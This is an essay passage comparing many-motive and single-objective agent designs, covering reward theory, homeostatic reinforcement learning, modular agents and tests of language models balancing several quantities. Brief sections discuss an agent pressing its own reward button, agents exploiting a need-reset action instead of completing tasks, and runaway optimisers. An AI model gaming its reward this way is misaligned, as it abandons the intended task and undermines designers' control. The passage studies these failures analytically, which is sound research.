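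In *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, Kaj Sotala (2019) argues that much writing on rationality wrongly assumes that a human being is an agent with beliefs and goals. He calls this a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works until the details it hides start to affect the result. Sotala explains akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, as a disagreement between subagents. He suggests that people can switch to a better course of action when the mind as a whole is confident enough that the new course is better, no powerful subagent blocks it, and they have spare time and energy to try it.

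*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, a later post in his series, points out that many ways of combining several agents' preferences don't produce a consistent ordering. Suppose three of a woman's concerns rank her options for the evening like this:

| Concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | swim | dinner | report |
| Friendship | dinner | report | swim |
| Career | report | swim | dinner |

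Swimming beats dinner, dinner beats finishing the report, and finishing the report beats swimming, each by two votes to one. If a machine asks her to choose between swimming and dinner, and then between the winner and the report, it will conclude that she wants to finish the report. If it starts with dinner and the report, it will conclude that she wants to swim. This is a simple case of the power Kulveit feared a machine would gain by choosing the questions.

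One critic in the discussion of Kulveit's post thought it would be good news if a mind were made of many agents. If each had its own utility function, the critic argued, aligning a machine with all of them would be "not too hard", provided someone could find a fair way to divide the benefits. But fairness between parts depends on how many there are, and Plato's argument showed how hard they are to count. If reason, spirit and appetite have one vote each, reason and spirit can outvote appetite, but if hunger, thirst and lust are counted separately, the appetites have three votes out of five.

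Sotala allows that the parts may be passive, more like sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. If so, a machine would not owe the parts fairness or anything else, but it would still have to decide which set of beliefs to rely on when the sets disagree.

Both writers present their models tentatively. Kulveit has no formal training in neuroscience, and in the discussion he put his confidence in active inference as a basic design of the mind at 0.6. He has since co-founded a research group that studies systems made up of both people and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). His practical point holds even if the details are wrong, because it requires only that a person's motives sometimes conflict and that the result depends on how she is asked. The motives do not conflict about everything. Kulveit expects the parts to agree easily that it is better not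 to die a horrible death, and a machine could act on that without knowing how many parts there are.

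## Deciding whether a single objective could do the same work

A machine could more easily serve someone with conflicting motives if one quantity captured everything she wants. The designer of the nursery would also have less to do, because he could score every outcome, tell the nursemaid to maximize the total, and treat motive generators and attention filters only as shortcuts for finding the best order quickly.

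Whether this would work depends on what "having a single objective" means. People use the phrase for at least three claims:

- An observer can describe the agent's behaviour as maximising one quantity.
- A designer trained the agent by rewarding it with one quantity.
- The agent itself represents one quantity and chooses whatever it expects to increase it.

Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation can be described as maximising a single reward. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, one can define a reward of +1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and −1 for anything else. This works even for a nursemaid that ignores every baby. It also works for Bryson's list of drives and Norman's alarms, provided that the "situation" includes their internal settings. Describing an agent this way therefore doesn't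 show which architecture it has.

### What training with a reward produces

An agent trained on one quantity need not pursue that quantity. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in 2022 with the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it. Those computations were probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the robot's tendency to deal with rubbish grows. Later it may learn what the button does and consider pressing it itself. But that would train it to press the button more often and put away less rubbish, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason not to press it.

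Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward need not produce agents that seek it, just as natural selection favoured genes that spread without producing people who try to spread their genes as widely as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies the reward. If robots are rewarded for finding a bin that is the only red object in the room, a robot that looks for red objects will score as well as one that looks for reward.

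This shows that training doesn't automatically produce a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show that training rarely does. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern as arguing, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. One difficulty for Turner is that a simple training method can produce an agent that does its own learning and planning, and this inner process may aim at reward. Turner has also withdrawn an argument that assumed an agent would form other goals before it had any concept of reward. A language model encounters text about reward before this kind of training begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the training could strengthen.

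Theories of human motivation face a similar problem. De Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that drive learning, and yet be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. A sweet taste could easily be an innate signal, but few people would say that tasting sweet things is their main aim in life.

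If Turner is right, the designer of the nursery could train the nursemaid on a single score and the nursemaid could still develop separate concerns for ditches, batteries and injuries. Its success would show that a single score is enough for training, but not that an agent can do without many motives.

### The case for a single scale

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known argument that a rational agent should have a single scale. They considered an agent that compares gambles as well as certain outcomes and whose preferences satisfy four axioms.

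| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds |
| Continuity | if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |

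They proved that such an agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility. We can work out these numbers from the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose the nursemaid ranks saving the first baby above recharging the second, and recharging the second above doing nothing. If recharging is exactly as good to it as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of saving the first baby and a 30 per cent chance of doing nothing, we can set the utility of the rescue at 1, doing nothing at 0 and recharging at 0.7.

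Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a similar idea for agents that act over time. His reward hypothesis holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what conditions an agent's goals must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or sequences of observations and actions.

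The four axioms are nearly sufficient. If every history has a utility, the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility. But calculating that reward might require remembering the entire history. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's latest experience, and this requires a fifth axiom. Suppose a history that ends with a rescue is 10 points better than one that ends with tidying, and the designer adds the same one-minute drive to the start of both. Under this axiom, the drive may leave the difference at 10 or shrink it, say to 9, but it may not increase the difference or reverse the preference. The proportion by which the difference shrinks may depend only on the drive.

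Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They say the result neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who thinks a sensible goal can't be expressed as a reward should now be able to say which axiom that goal violates. Evidence that people's choices violate the axioms doesn't settle the matter, because people may have goals that satisfy the axioms but pursue them badly.

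In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, invent tools for quarrying them and persuade people to help. An agent pursuing a very simple reward in a complicated world could therefore need perception, planning and language.

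### Several needs in one reward

A reward for pebbles serves one concern. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, showed how a single reward can serve several needs and change as they change. Each need has a set point, as in Dörner's Psi theory, and the animal's overall drive is its distance from all the set points at once. If *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the deficits, the drive is

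*D* = (*d*<sub>1</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>*n*</sup> + …)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces *D*.

Suppose an animal lacks 8 units of food and 2 of water, and both exponents are 2, which makes *D* the ordinary straight-line distance. The drive is then √68, or about 8.25. Two units of food would lower it to √40, a reward of about 1.9. Two units of water would lower it to √64, a reward of only 0.25. The animal therefore looks for food first. If it were not hungry at all, the same drink would give a reward of 2. Hunger thus makes water less rewarding, even though the design includes no rule for one drive to suppress another.

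Keramati and Gutkin require *n* > *m* > 1. Under that condition, the formula reproduces four facts about animals: they work harder for larger portions, find food more rewarding when they are hungrier, care less about one need when another is pressing, and prefer a safe option to a risky one with the same average. If both exponents were 2, just outside the condition, an animal that needed only food would get the same reward of 2 from two units of food whether it lacked 8 units or 2. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 2, the reward would be 7.9 if it lacked 8 units and 2.8 if it lacked 2.

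Maximising this reward also keeps the animal healthy, as long as it discounts later rewards. The reward at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel when we add up the rewards, and only the first and last remain. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers would earn the same total as one that never went hungry. If each later reward instead counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before, the total is

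*D*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − *γ*)(*D*<sub>1</sub> + *γD*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*D*<sub>3</sub> + …)

The animal can't change *D*<sub>0</sub>, its starting drive, so it gets the largest total by keeping later drives small, especially the next few.

The model can also explain how animals prevent a need from arising. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up at the cue made the later deviation smaller. A simple feedback loop would have responded only after the temperature fell.

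Keramati and Gutkin added an assumption to explain another experiment, in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, although both relieved the deficit. The assumption is that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and uses that estimate as the reward. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which contains no energy. But the animal then learns from the estimated reduction rather than the actual reduction that keeps it alive, and the two agree only as long as taste is a reliable guide. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends this approach to behaviour over longer periods.

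The model shows that priorities can change with need without a separate reward for each need. It still has a separate sensor and set point for each one, so it resembles a many-motive design until it combines the deficits. Someone, or evolution, must also have set how many degrees of body temperature count as much as a gram of glucose.

### What fixed weights miss

Silver and his co-authors wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that some good compromises have no weights that would select them. Suppose an animal scores three outcomes for food and water:

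| Outcome | Food | Water | Total with weights *w* and 1 − *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If *w* is at least a half, A scores 5 or more, and if *w* is less than a half, B scores more than 5. C scores 4 whatever the weights, so the animal never chooses it. A rule that favours the worse-off need does choose C, because that need gets 4 under C and 0 under A or B.

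This is a sound objection to fixed weights, but "the score of the worse-off need" is also a single number, as is Keramati and Gutkin's drive. Suppose the exponents in their formula are 2 and the animal starts with deficits of 10 and 10. Outcome A leaves deficits of 0 and 10 and a drive of 10. Outcome C leaves deficits of 6 and 6 and a drive of about 8.5, so it earns the larger reward. A designer who wants compromises can therefore keep a scalar reward and change the formula.

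C is also less attractive if the animal can alternate. By choosing A one day and B the next, it would average 5 of each per day, compared with 4 of each from C. C makes sense when the animal has only one chance to choose, or when it would die of thirst on a day without water.

Vamplew and colleagues' second example is a lexicographic goal, in which no amount of one thing makes up for any loss of another. Suppose the nursemaid should never accept any extra risk to a baby for the sake of tidiness. The designer might give a baby's life 1,000 points and each toy put away 1 point. The nursemaid would then accept a one-in-10,000 risk to a baby, an average loss of 0.1 points, to put away a single toy. A larger weight lowers the risk it will accept, but never to zero. A lexicographic goal violates the continuity axiom, and no utility function can represent it. But few people really have such goals.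 Even parents who would never knowingly trade a child's life for convenience accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive their children to the shops.

They also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it has produced animals that separately want food, water, warmth and company, and no known brain signal represents total reward. Dopamine seems to signal how much an outcome differs from what the animal expected. Part of the prefrontal cortex may represent values in something like a common currency, but its exchange rate with each need changes with the animal's state. This is good evidence against fixed weights but weaker evidence against a single reward, since the exchange rate between food and water also changes in Keramati and Gutkin's model, which uses a single reward.

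Their more convincing argument is practical. An agent that keeps separate records of how its actions affect each objective can adapt when its priorities change. Suppose one trip is worth 4 points for batteries and 1 for injuries, while another is worth 1 for batteries and 3 for injuries. The nursemaid prefers the first trip, 5 points to 4. If the designer decides that injuries should count double, the totals become 6 and 7. A nursemaid that has stored the separate scores can switch at once, but one that has stored only the totals has to learn again from experience. Separate records would also let it explain a decision by saying what it gave up, and ask a person when it is unsure about a trade-off. It could do all this and still choose between trips by adding up the scores.

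Vamplew and colleagues concede that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, including learning and imitation. They are more worried about an agent that maximises such a reward without limit. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world's resources and enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They suggest giving agents separate objectives for things like safety, but admit that this wouldn't guarantee control of an agent much more intelligent than people. A list of objectives, like a single score, can leave out something important. And if Turner is right, an agent trained to collect pebbles may come to want something else, which could be more or less dangerous. The designer would then have to find out what the agent had learned to want, however many objectives were used to train it.

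### Goals that need a memory

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be conveyed to a reward-maximising agent through any Markov reward. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, or a ranking of the sequences of events that could result, and found that each kind includes tasks with this problem.

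One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". Suppose a nanny should patrol the fence either clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as it never turns back. The reward can depend only on where the nanny is and which way it goes. For both patrols to earn the highest possible total, both directions must be equally good at every post. But then a nanny that reverses at every post, and so never gets round the nursery, also earns the highest total. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the general rule. A Markov reward can only determine which actions are best in each state, and any mixture of best actions is also best. For the same reason, no such reward can make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

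Tasks with no suitable reward are fairly common. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a reward whenever one exists. But Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

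The patrol is easy to fix by adding the nanny's last direction of movement to its state, so that the designer can penalise turning back. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, tasks of this type violate only the fifth axiom, which concerns the agent's latest experience. The proof therefore gives a designer reason to add a memory to the agent, but does not show that the agent needs a second objective.

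### Limits on risk

Memory does not help with a goal that violates the independence axiom. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals have such goals. They accept that having many drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines the drives into one number. Their objection is that, since a body has lethal limits, a drive works more like a condition the animal has to satisfy than a quantity it tries to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget.

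Suppose the budget allows an average risk of death of 2 per cent a month, and the animal can feed in three places:

| Place | Food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 4% |
| Thicket | 4 | 2% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

Given a choice between the field and the thicket, the animal chooses the thicket, because the field exceeds the budget. Now suppose a coin toss will send it to the burrow half the time, whichever it chooses. The field then gives an average of 5 units of food at a risk of 2 per cent, and the thicket gives 2 units at 1 per cent. Both are within the budget, so it chooses the field. Adding the same chance of the burrow to both options reverses its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity.

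Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty per percentage point of risk can't make an equal division of time between the field and the burrow uniquely best. If each percentage point subtracts 2.5 units of food from the score, the field and the burrow both score 0 and the thicket scores −1. Dividing its time equally between the field and the burrow is then one of the animal's best options, but spending all its time in the field scores just as well, at twice the permitted risk. Any other penalty would make either the field or the burrow strictly better than the other.

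The example shows that keeping to a risk budget and counting death as a penalty are different goals. It's less clear that an animal ought to have the budget. Once the coin toss has sent it to the field, its risk is 4 per cent, even though the coin could have landed the other way. An animal that cared about staying alive would seem to do better with the penalty. But a learner with a penalty can still have trouble with lethal limits, since it can't learn from dying. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units from their set point and learned by trial to move towards it, and at least one strayed as far as 61. If the lethal limit had been 50, that agent would have died before learning to turn back.

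Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails. Evolution produces many ways of staying alive, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. Even if that is true, it provides little evidence about one animal's preferences, because organisms don't choose which species to be. Hamidi and Deacon try to extend the argument to individuals using theories in which something like natural selection occurs among patterns of activity in a single brain, but they acknowledge that they have not shown how their account of life's origins would produce such a process there. They also cite trials in which agents with several competing learners did better than agents with one.

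### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the axiom that conflicts most directly with the many-motive view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing a goal as a reward requires assuming that any two outcomes can be compared. Beaudoin and Sloman thought that a person's health and her friendships often cannot be compared.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose a woman has no preference between an evening swim and dinner with a friend. If she is indifferent, the offer of a free coffee after the swim should make her prefer the swim. If she still has no preference, the two options are incomparable to her.

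In 2019, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent with such gaps as a committee in which every member has a veto. Here, one member cares about health and the other about friendship, and the woman changes her plans only if neither objects. The health member vetoes switching from the swim to dinner, and the friendship member vetoes switching from dinner to the swim, with or without coffee. Her choice depends on what she had already planned, so a single ranking of the options can't explain it. Yet nobody can exploit her with a series of swaps, because each swap she accepts leaves both members at least as well off.

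An agent that is more willing to swap can end up worse off. Suppose the woman accepts any exchange unless she prefers what she already has. She starts with the swim and the coffee and swaps them for dinner, since she prefers neither option. She then swaps dinner for a swim without coffee, for the same reason. She has lost the coffee and gained nothing, which she could have avoided by refusing both offers. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could now charge her to get the coffee back. They have used it to argue that a rational agent must have complete preferences.

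The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that this doesn't follow. The theorems people cite for it, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume completeness, so they can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose out. He also proposed that an agent can avoid the money pump simply by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the swim with coffee, the woman may go to dinner, but she will refuse the swim without coffee. This requires her to remember what she has turned down, but not to decide whether swimming is better than dinner.

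She now behaves as if she preferred dinner to the plain swim, but only because of the choice she made earlier. If she had begun with dinner and no other offers, she could still have swapped it for the plain swim. The rule adds a constraint that depends on her history, much as one of Bratman's intentions does, but the gap in her preferences remains.

Vetoes can make the committee miss opportunities. Suppose a coin decides each week which of two offers the woman receives. One would lower her health by 1 point and raise her friendship by 5, and the other would lower her friendship by 1 and raise her health by 5. Her committee vetoes either offer. If both members agreed beforehand to accept whichever offer came, each would gain 2 points a week on average. Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that members therefore have a reason to make such agreements, and that the committee will tend to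 become an agent with a single utility function.

The agreement in this example only commits them to accept a loss of 1 point in health or friendship for a gain of 5 in the other, which allows any exchange rate between one-fifth and five points of health for a point of friendship. They could still disagree about an offer of 2 points for 1. Further agreements would narrow the range, and an agent that met enough varied offers might end up very close to a common scale without having started with one.

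An observer could describe the committee as maximising one quantity even before then. If its members choose among complete plans, including plans that depend on a coin toss, and always pick one that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off, then some pair of weights gives the chosen plan the highest weighted total available. The observer can work out suitable weights after the committee has chosen. But if nothing inside the committee fixes those weights, it may choose next month's plan as though friendship counted for twice as much, so weights worked out from one choice may not predict the next.

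## Testing many-motive designs against single-objective designs

An observer may be able to find weights for a single objective that fit the choices of a many-motive design, but that doesn't show whether the many-motive design is worth building. To find out which design looks after the babies better, someone has to build both a many-motive and a single-objective version and run them in the same nursery.

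### What a fair comparison needs

Both designs should have the same information. If a nursemaid receives a single reward of 3 after sending an order, the order may have recharged a baby, worth 3, or saved one from the ditch, worth 9, while an untreated injury subtracted 6. A nursemaid that receives the scores separately can tell these cases apart. If it learns faster, the extra information may be the whole reason, so the experimenter should give both nursemaids the separate scores.

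The designs being compared should have the same computing budget, including the time they take to decide, and the same amount of tuning. Unequal tuning made Edmund's lead over Tyrrell's animal hard to interpret.

The choice of measure can decide which design wins. Liu and colleagues scored their agents by survival, and the agent they had trained directly to survive came first. A score based on the least-satisfied need would favour a design built to protect that need. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) recommends that benchmarks report results for every objective and make any combination of them explicit. One design is then clearly better if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

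The experimenter should also vary how fast needs grow and how often conditions change, since a design that suits slow, predictable needs may fail when needs grow quickly or unpredictably. The experimenter should change only one part of the design at a time. An agent with a separate learner for each need usually differs from an agent with one learner in both its rewards and its networks, so comparing the two complete agents can't show which difference matters.

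### One learner or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs. Its simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated near a different corner. The animal has an internal level for each resource, which starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and falls by 0.004 at every step. It sees its own levels and the nine squares around it, and it moves one square at a time. Standing where a resource is plentiful raises the matching level while the other three keep falling. The animal has a single life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its needs grow.

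Both designs used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The single learner had one network, and its reward was the reduction in Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive. The modular agent had four networks, each rewarded for one need only. It added up the four estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

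This adding rule puts all four needs on a common scale. The experiment therefore compares learning about needs separately with learning about them together. It doesn't test whether an agent can work without a common scale.

The comparison was fair in several respects. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so each of the four small networks had about a quarter as many as the large one. Every network received the same inputs. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents the discount factor that suited the single learner best. They scored the agents by how far the four levels were from their set points in the second half of the run, which neither agent's reward matched exactly.

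The agents began by moving at random and gradually cut their random moves to 1 per cent. The single learner did better the longer this reduction took, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did about equally well however short the reduction was, and with almost no random exploration it matched or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's pursuit of its own goal provides exploration for the others. When hunger takes the agent to the food, the water network learns about a place it would not have led the agent to visit.

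Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The single learner then had trouble keeping the other three levels steady and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent was hardly affected.

The same group extended this work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). In various simulated worlds, modular agents again explored without outside encouragement and coped better with change. They also balanced their needs better than single learners as the number of needs increased. The group attributed these advantages to the modular agents' exploration and more efficient internal representations.

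### Whether tuning or exploration could close the gap

More exploration closes at least part of the gap in the 2022 experiment, since the single learner kept improving as its random period grew. But the score leaves out the first 15,000 steps, so it doesn't count any harm from moving at random for up to 10,000 of them. Dulberg and colleagues increased exploration only through random moves, and a bonus for visiting new squares might have helped the single learner more. Another test would be to train the single learner on a recording of the modular agent's moves. If it then did as well as the modular agent, better exploration would explain the difference.

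The tuning leaves more room for doubt. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.5, which made them extremely short-sighted. A reward ten steps away, roughly the distance between neighbouring corners, counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The agents were also under little time pressure, because a level took 1,250 steps to fall from 5 to 0. The result may not carry over to agents that plan journeys or have to meet deadlines.

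A more serious problem with the fixed-level test is that the two designs had different rewards. The single learner was rewarded for reducing a combined drive, the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power. Suppose every level is 1 unit from its set point. Restoring one level lowers the drive from √4 to √3, a reward of 0.27. Now suppose the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 units too high. Restoring one of the others lowers the drive from √50,628 to √50,627, a reward of only 0.002, about 120 times smaller. In the modular agent, the network for the restored level receives a reward of 1 in both cases.

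The single learner may therefore have failed because of the formula, not because it was a single learner. Keramati and Gutkin chose a formula in which a pressing need makes the others matter less, which works badly when the animal can do nothing about that need. A fairer test would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards, which is still a single objective.

There is some evidence that longer training does not always make up for the wrong structure. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, undivided networks improved when trained ten times longer, but they still adapted to unfamiliar tasks less well than modular ones. The modules in that study did not correspond to needs, so it is only indirect evidence about Dulberg's result.

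Other researchers have kept developing single learners. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) uses one learner for a two-resource problem and contrasts this with Dulberg's approach. Success with two needs would be compatible with the 2023 results, because the modular agents' advantage there appeared as the number of needs grew.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

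Another experiment shows why a proof about the best behaviour under a reward can't replace a test. In Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents in a grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They received up to 1 point for finishing, with a small deduction for slowness. They also had three growing needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Relieving these needs earned a reward, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. An agent can't collect more relief than it starts out lacking, so this reward could total at most 0.75 per episode.

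Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 with it. In a second task, the number fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

Reaching the goal can earn more reward than giving up. An agent that reset its needs once and then took a typical 17-step route to the goal would earn about 1.7 points before discounting, while one that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found a successful route that earned more than this limit in every one. The agents did not learn such routes, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Deducting 0.1 points for each reset restored success in every run, but deducting 0.01 did not.

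Metoyer's agents added their needs and the task into one reward, so this is a failure of a single-objective learner, but separate learners might each favor the reset just as strongly. The failure counts against assuming that a limited reward is safe because an agent can't gain much by exploiting it.

The experiment also illustrates why a design's parts need separate tests. The rewards for picking up objects and opening doors guided the agent through the steps of the task. Once Metoyer controlled for this guidance, the growing needs did not improve exploration.

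### Language models that had to keep quantities in balance

In 2024, Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, published a set of grid worlds for testing whether agents, including reinforcement learners and language models, can balance several needs over a long period. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid, so a language model only had to answer with one or two numbers each turn. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 turns on each of four tasks.

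| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One need | keep a randomly changing level near its target | both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | do the same for two independent levels | models sometimes drove one level far above its target |
| Two totals | divide up to ten units a turn, with each total worth less per unit as it grew | models often put everything into one total |
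| Renewable resource | harvest steadily without running down the stock | Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini too little |

The models saw the full history of the run and received the reward for each objective separately. They often did well at first. In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini held both levels close to their targets for 41 turns, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above a target of 100. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with few interruptions, until it was adding 325. The level finished almost 11,000 above its target.

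Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to describe the kinds of failure rather than rank the models, so they do not report failure rates, but they published logs that others could use to calculate them.

They argue that the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers, agents that keep increasing one quantity at the expense of everything else. The resemblance is real, but the models were not maximising their reward. In one run with two totals, Haiku put all ten units into the first total on every turn from the eleventh. By the last turn, this earned about 0.9 points, while putting them into the second total would have earned about 6.3 and reduced an imbalance penalty that had reached 460. Haiku may have been maximising the first total for its own sake, or just repeating its last answer.

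Other runs look more like repetition. When harvesting the renewable resource, GPT-4o mini began cycling through 2, 3 and 4 units and continued to the end, when the stock was at its maximum of 20. By the task's formula, it could have taken 5 units every turn without reducing the stock, and a runaway maximiser would probably have taken more than it did. The steady increase from 15 to 325 also looks like a model continuing a number series. If the models had a general tendency to maximise, they should have overfilled the single need as well.

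Pihlakas and Kuriakose list copying as one of several possible explanations. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximisation when uncertain, or that long repetitive tasks change a model's internal state. A revised abstract of *BioBlue* emphasises copying but says that nobody has explained why these failures occur only with several objectives.

An experimenter could test the copying explanation by replacing the model's last 20 answers with balanced ones halfway through a failed run, while keeping the current levels the same. A model that had been copying itself should then become more balanced, while one that was pursuing a single quantity should go back to increasing it.

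The same model made every decision in these tests, so they don't compare a many-motive design with a single-objective one. They also lack a simple program for comparison. In the task with two needs, a rule that made up any shortfall and otherwise did nothing could not keep raising a level without limit, because it would never add to a level already above its target. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two totals improved their performance, but some failures remained.

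### Training language models on conflicting rewards

Most methods for training language models use a single objective, so developers have to choose a rule for combining concerns such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point to a published method that uses a weighted sum of the two, and they suspect that such training may teach models to prefer extremes.

Adding scores with fixed weights can select good compromises, but it misses poor ones, as Vamplew and colleagues pointed out. It would therefore push a model towards full compliance or outright refusal only when every cautious partial answer did badly on both scores.

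*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) tested another way of combining rewards by training a model with 7 billion parameters to give harmless answers of a desired length. Two existing methods struggled to balance these objectives, while the new one did well on both. In another test, with a much smaller model, the new method scored highest on both objectives. Since the new method could improve both at once, the older methods had not reached the point where improving one objective means sacrificing the other. This result is useful for training, but it provides little evidence of how a model handles a conflict it can't avoid.

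Some conflicts remain, such as the one between safety and efficiency. In *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) found this trade-off in learners that combine several estimates of value to explore cautiously. Comparing designs only on efficiency would make that caution look like a fault.

Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness don't show how a trained model settles a conflict between the two. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have weighed both concerns, or it may have learned a rule about requests of that type. To tell these apart, a researcher could vary the possible harm and the benefit separately. A model that weighs them should accept more risk when the benefit is greater, while a model that follows a rule about harm should start refusing at the same level of risk whatever the benefit.

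### A test in the nursery

In a simulated nursery, an experimenter could build one nursemaid with separate learners for ditches, batteries and injuries, and another with a single learner trained on a combined score for all three. Both would receive the same reports from the nannies and the same three scores. Each separate learner would use one score, and the nursemaid would add their estimates using the same weights that combine the scores for the single learner. Both nursemaids would have the same number of parameters and the same time to compute each decision, and the experimenter would try 200 settings for each in practice nurseries not used in the test.

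The experimenter would also build each nursemaid with and without an attention filter, making four versions in all. This would show whether any benefit came from the separate learners or from the filter. The clock would keep running while a nursemaid was thinking, because otherwise the filter could not save any time.

The main measures would be the number of babies lost, the minutes that babies spent with flat batteries, and the minutes that injuries went untreated. The experimenter would report all three separately, under five conditions:

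- on a quiet day, a report arrives every five minutes;
- on a busy day, twelve reports arrive every minute, and each takes five seconds to assess;
- at midday, the designer announces that injuries now count double;
- one baby's battery gauge sticks at zero, much as one of the levels in Dulberg's experiment stuck at 20;
- the nursemaid can clear a warning without sending a nanny, which tests for the failure that Metoyer found.

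Chance differences between training runs could easily mislead the experimenter. Suppose that the number of babies lost in 100 days has a standard deviation of 4 among nursemaids of the same design, and that a difference of 2 between versions would matter. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 63 trained nursemaids of each version. The experimenter should also write down the predictions beforehand. Metoyer did so and found no support for 9 of 23 hypotheses.

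| Result | What it would count for |
|---|---|
| Separate learners do better on all three measures, even after the single learner has trained ten times longer | keeping motives separate |
| Separate learners lead at first, but the single learner catches up | separate motives as an aid to learning, not a requirement for the finished agent |
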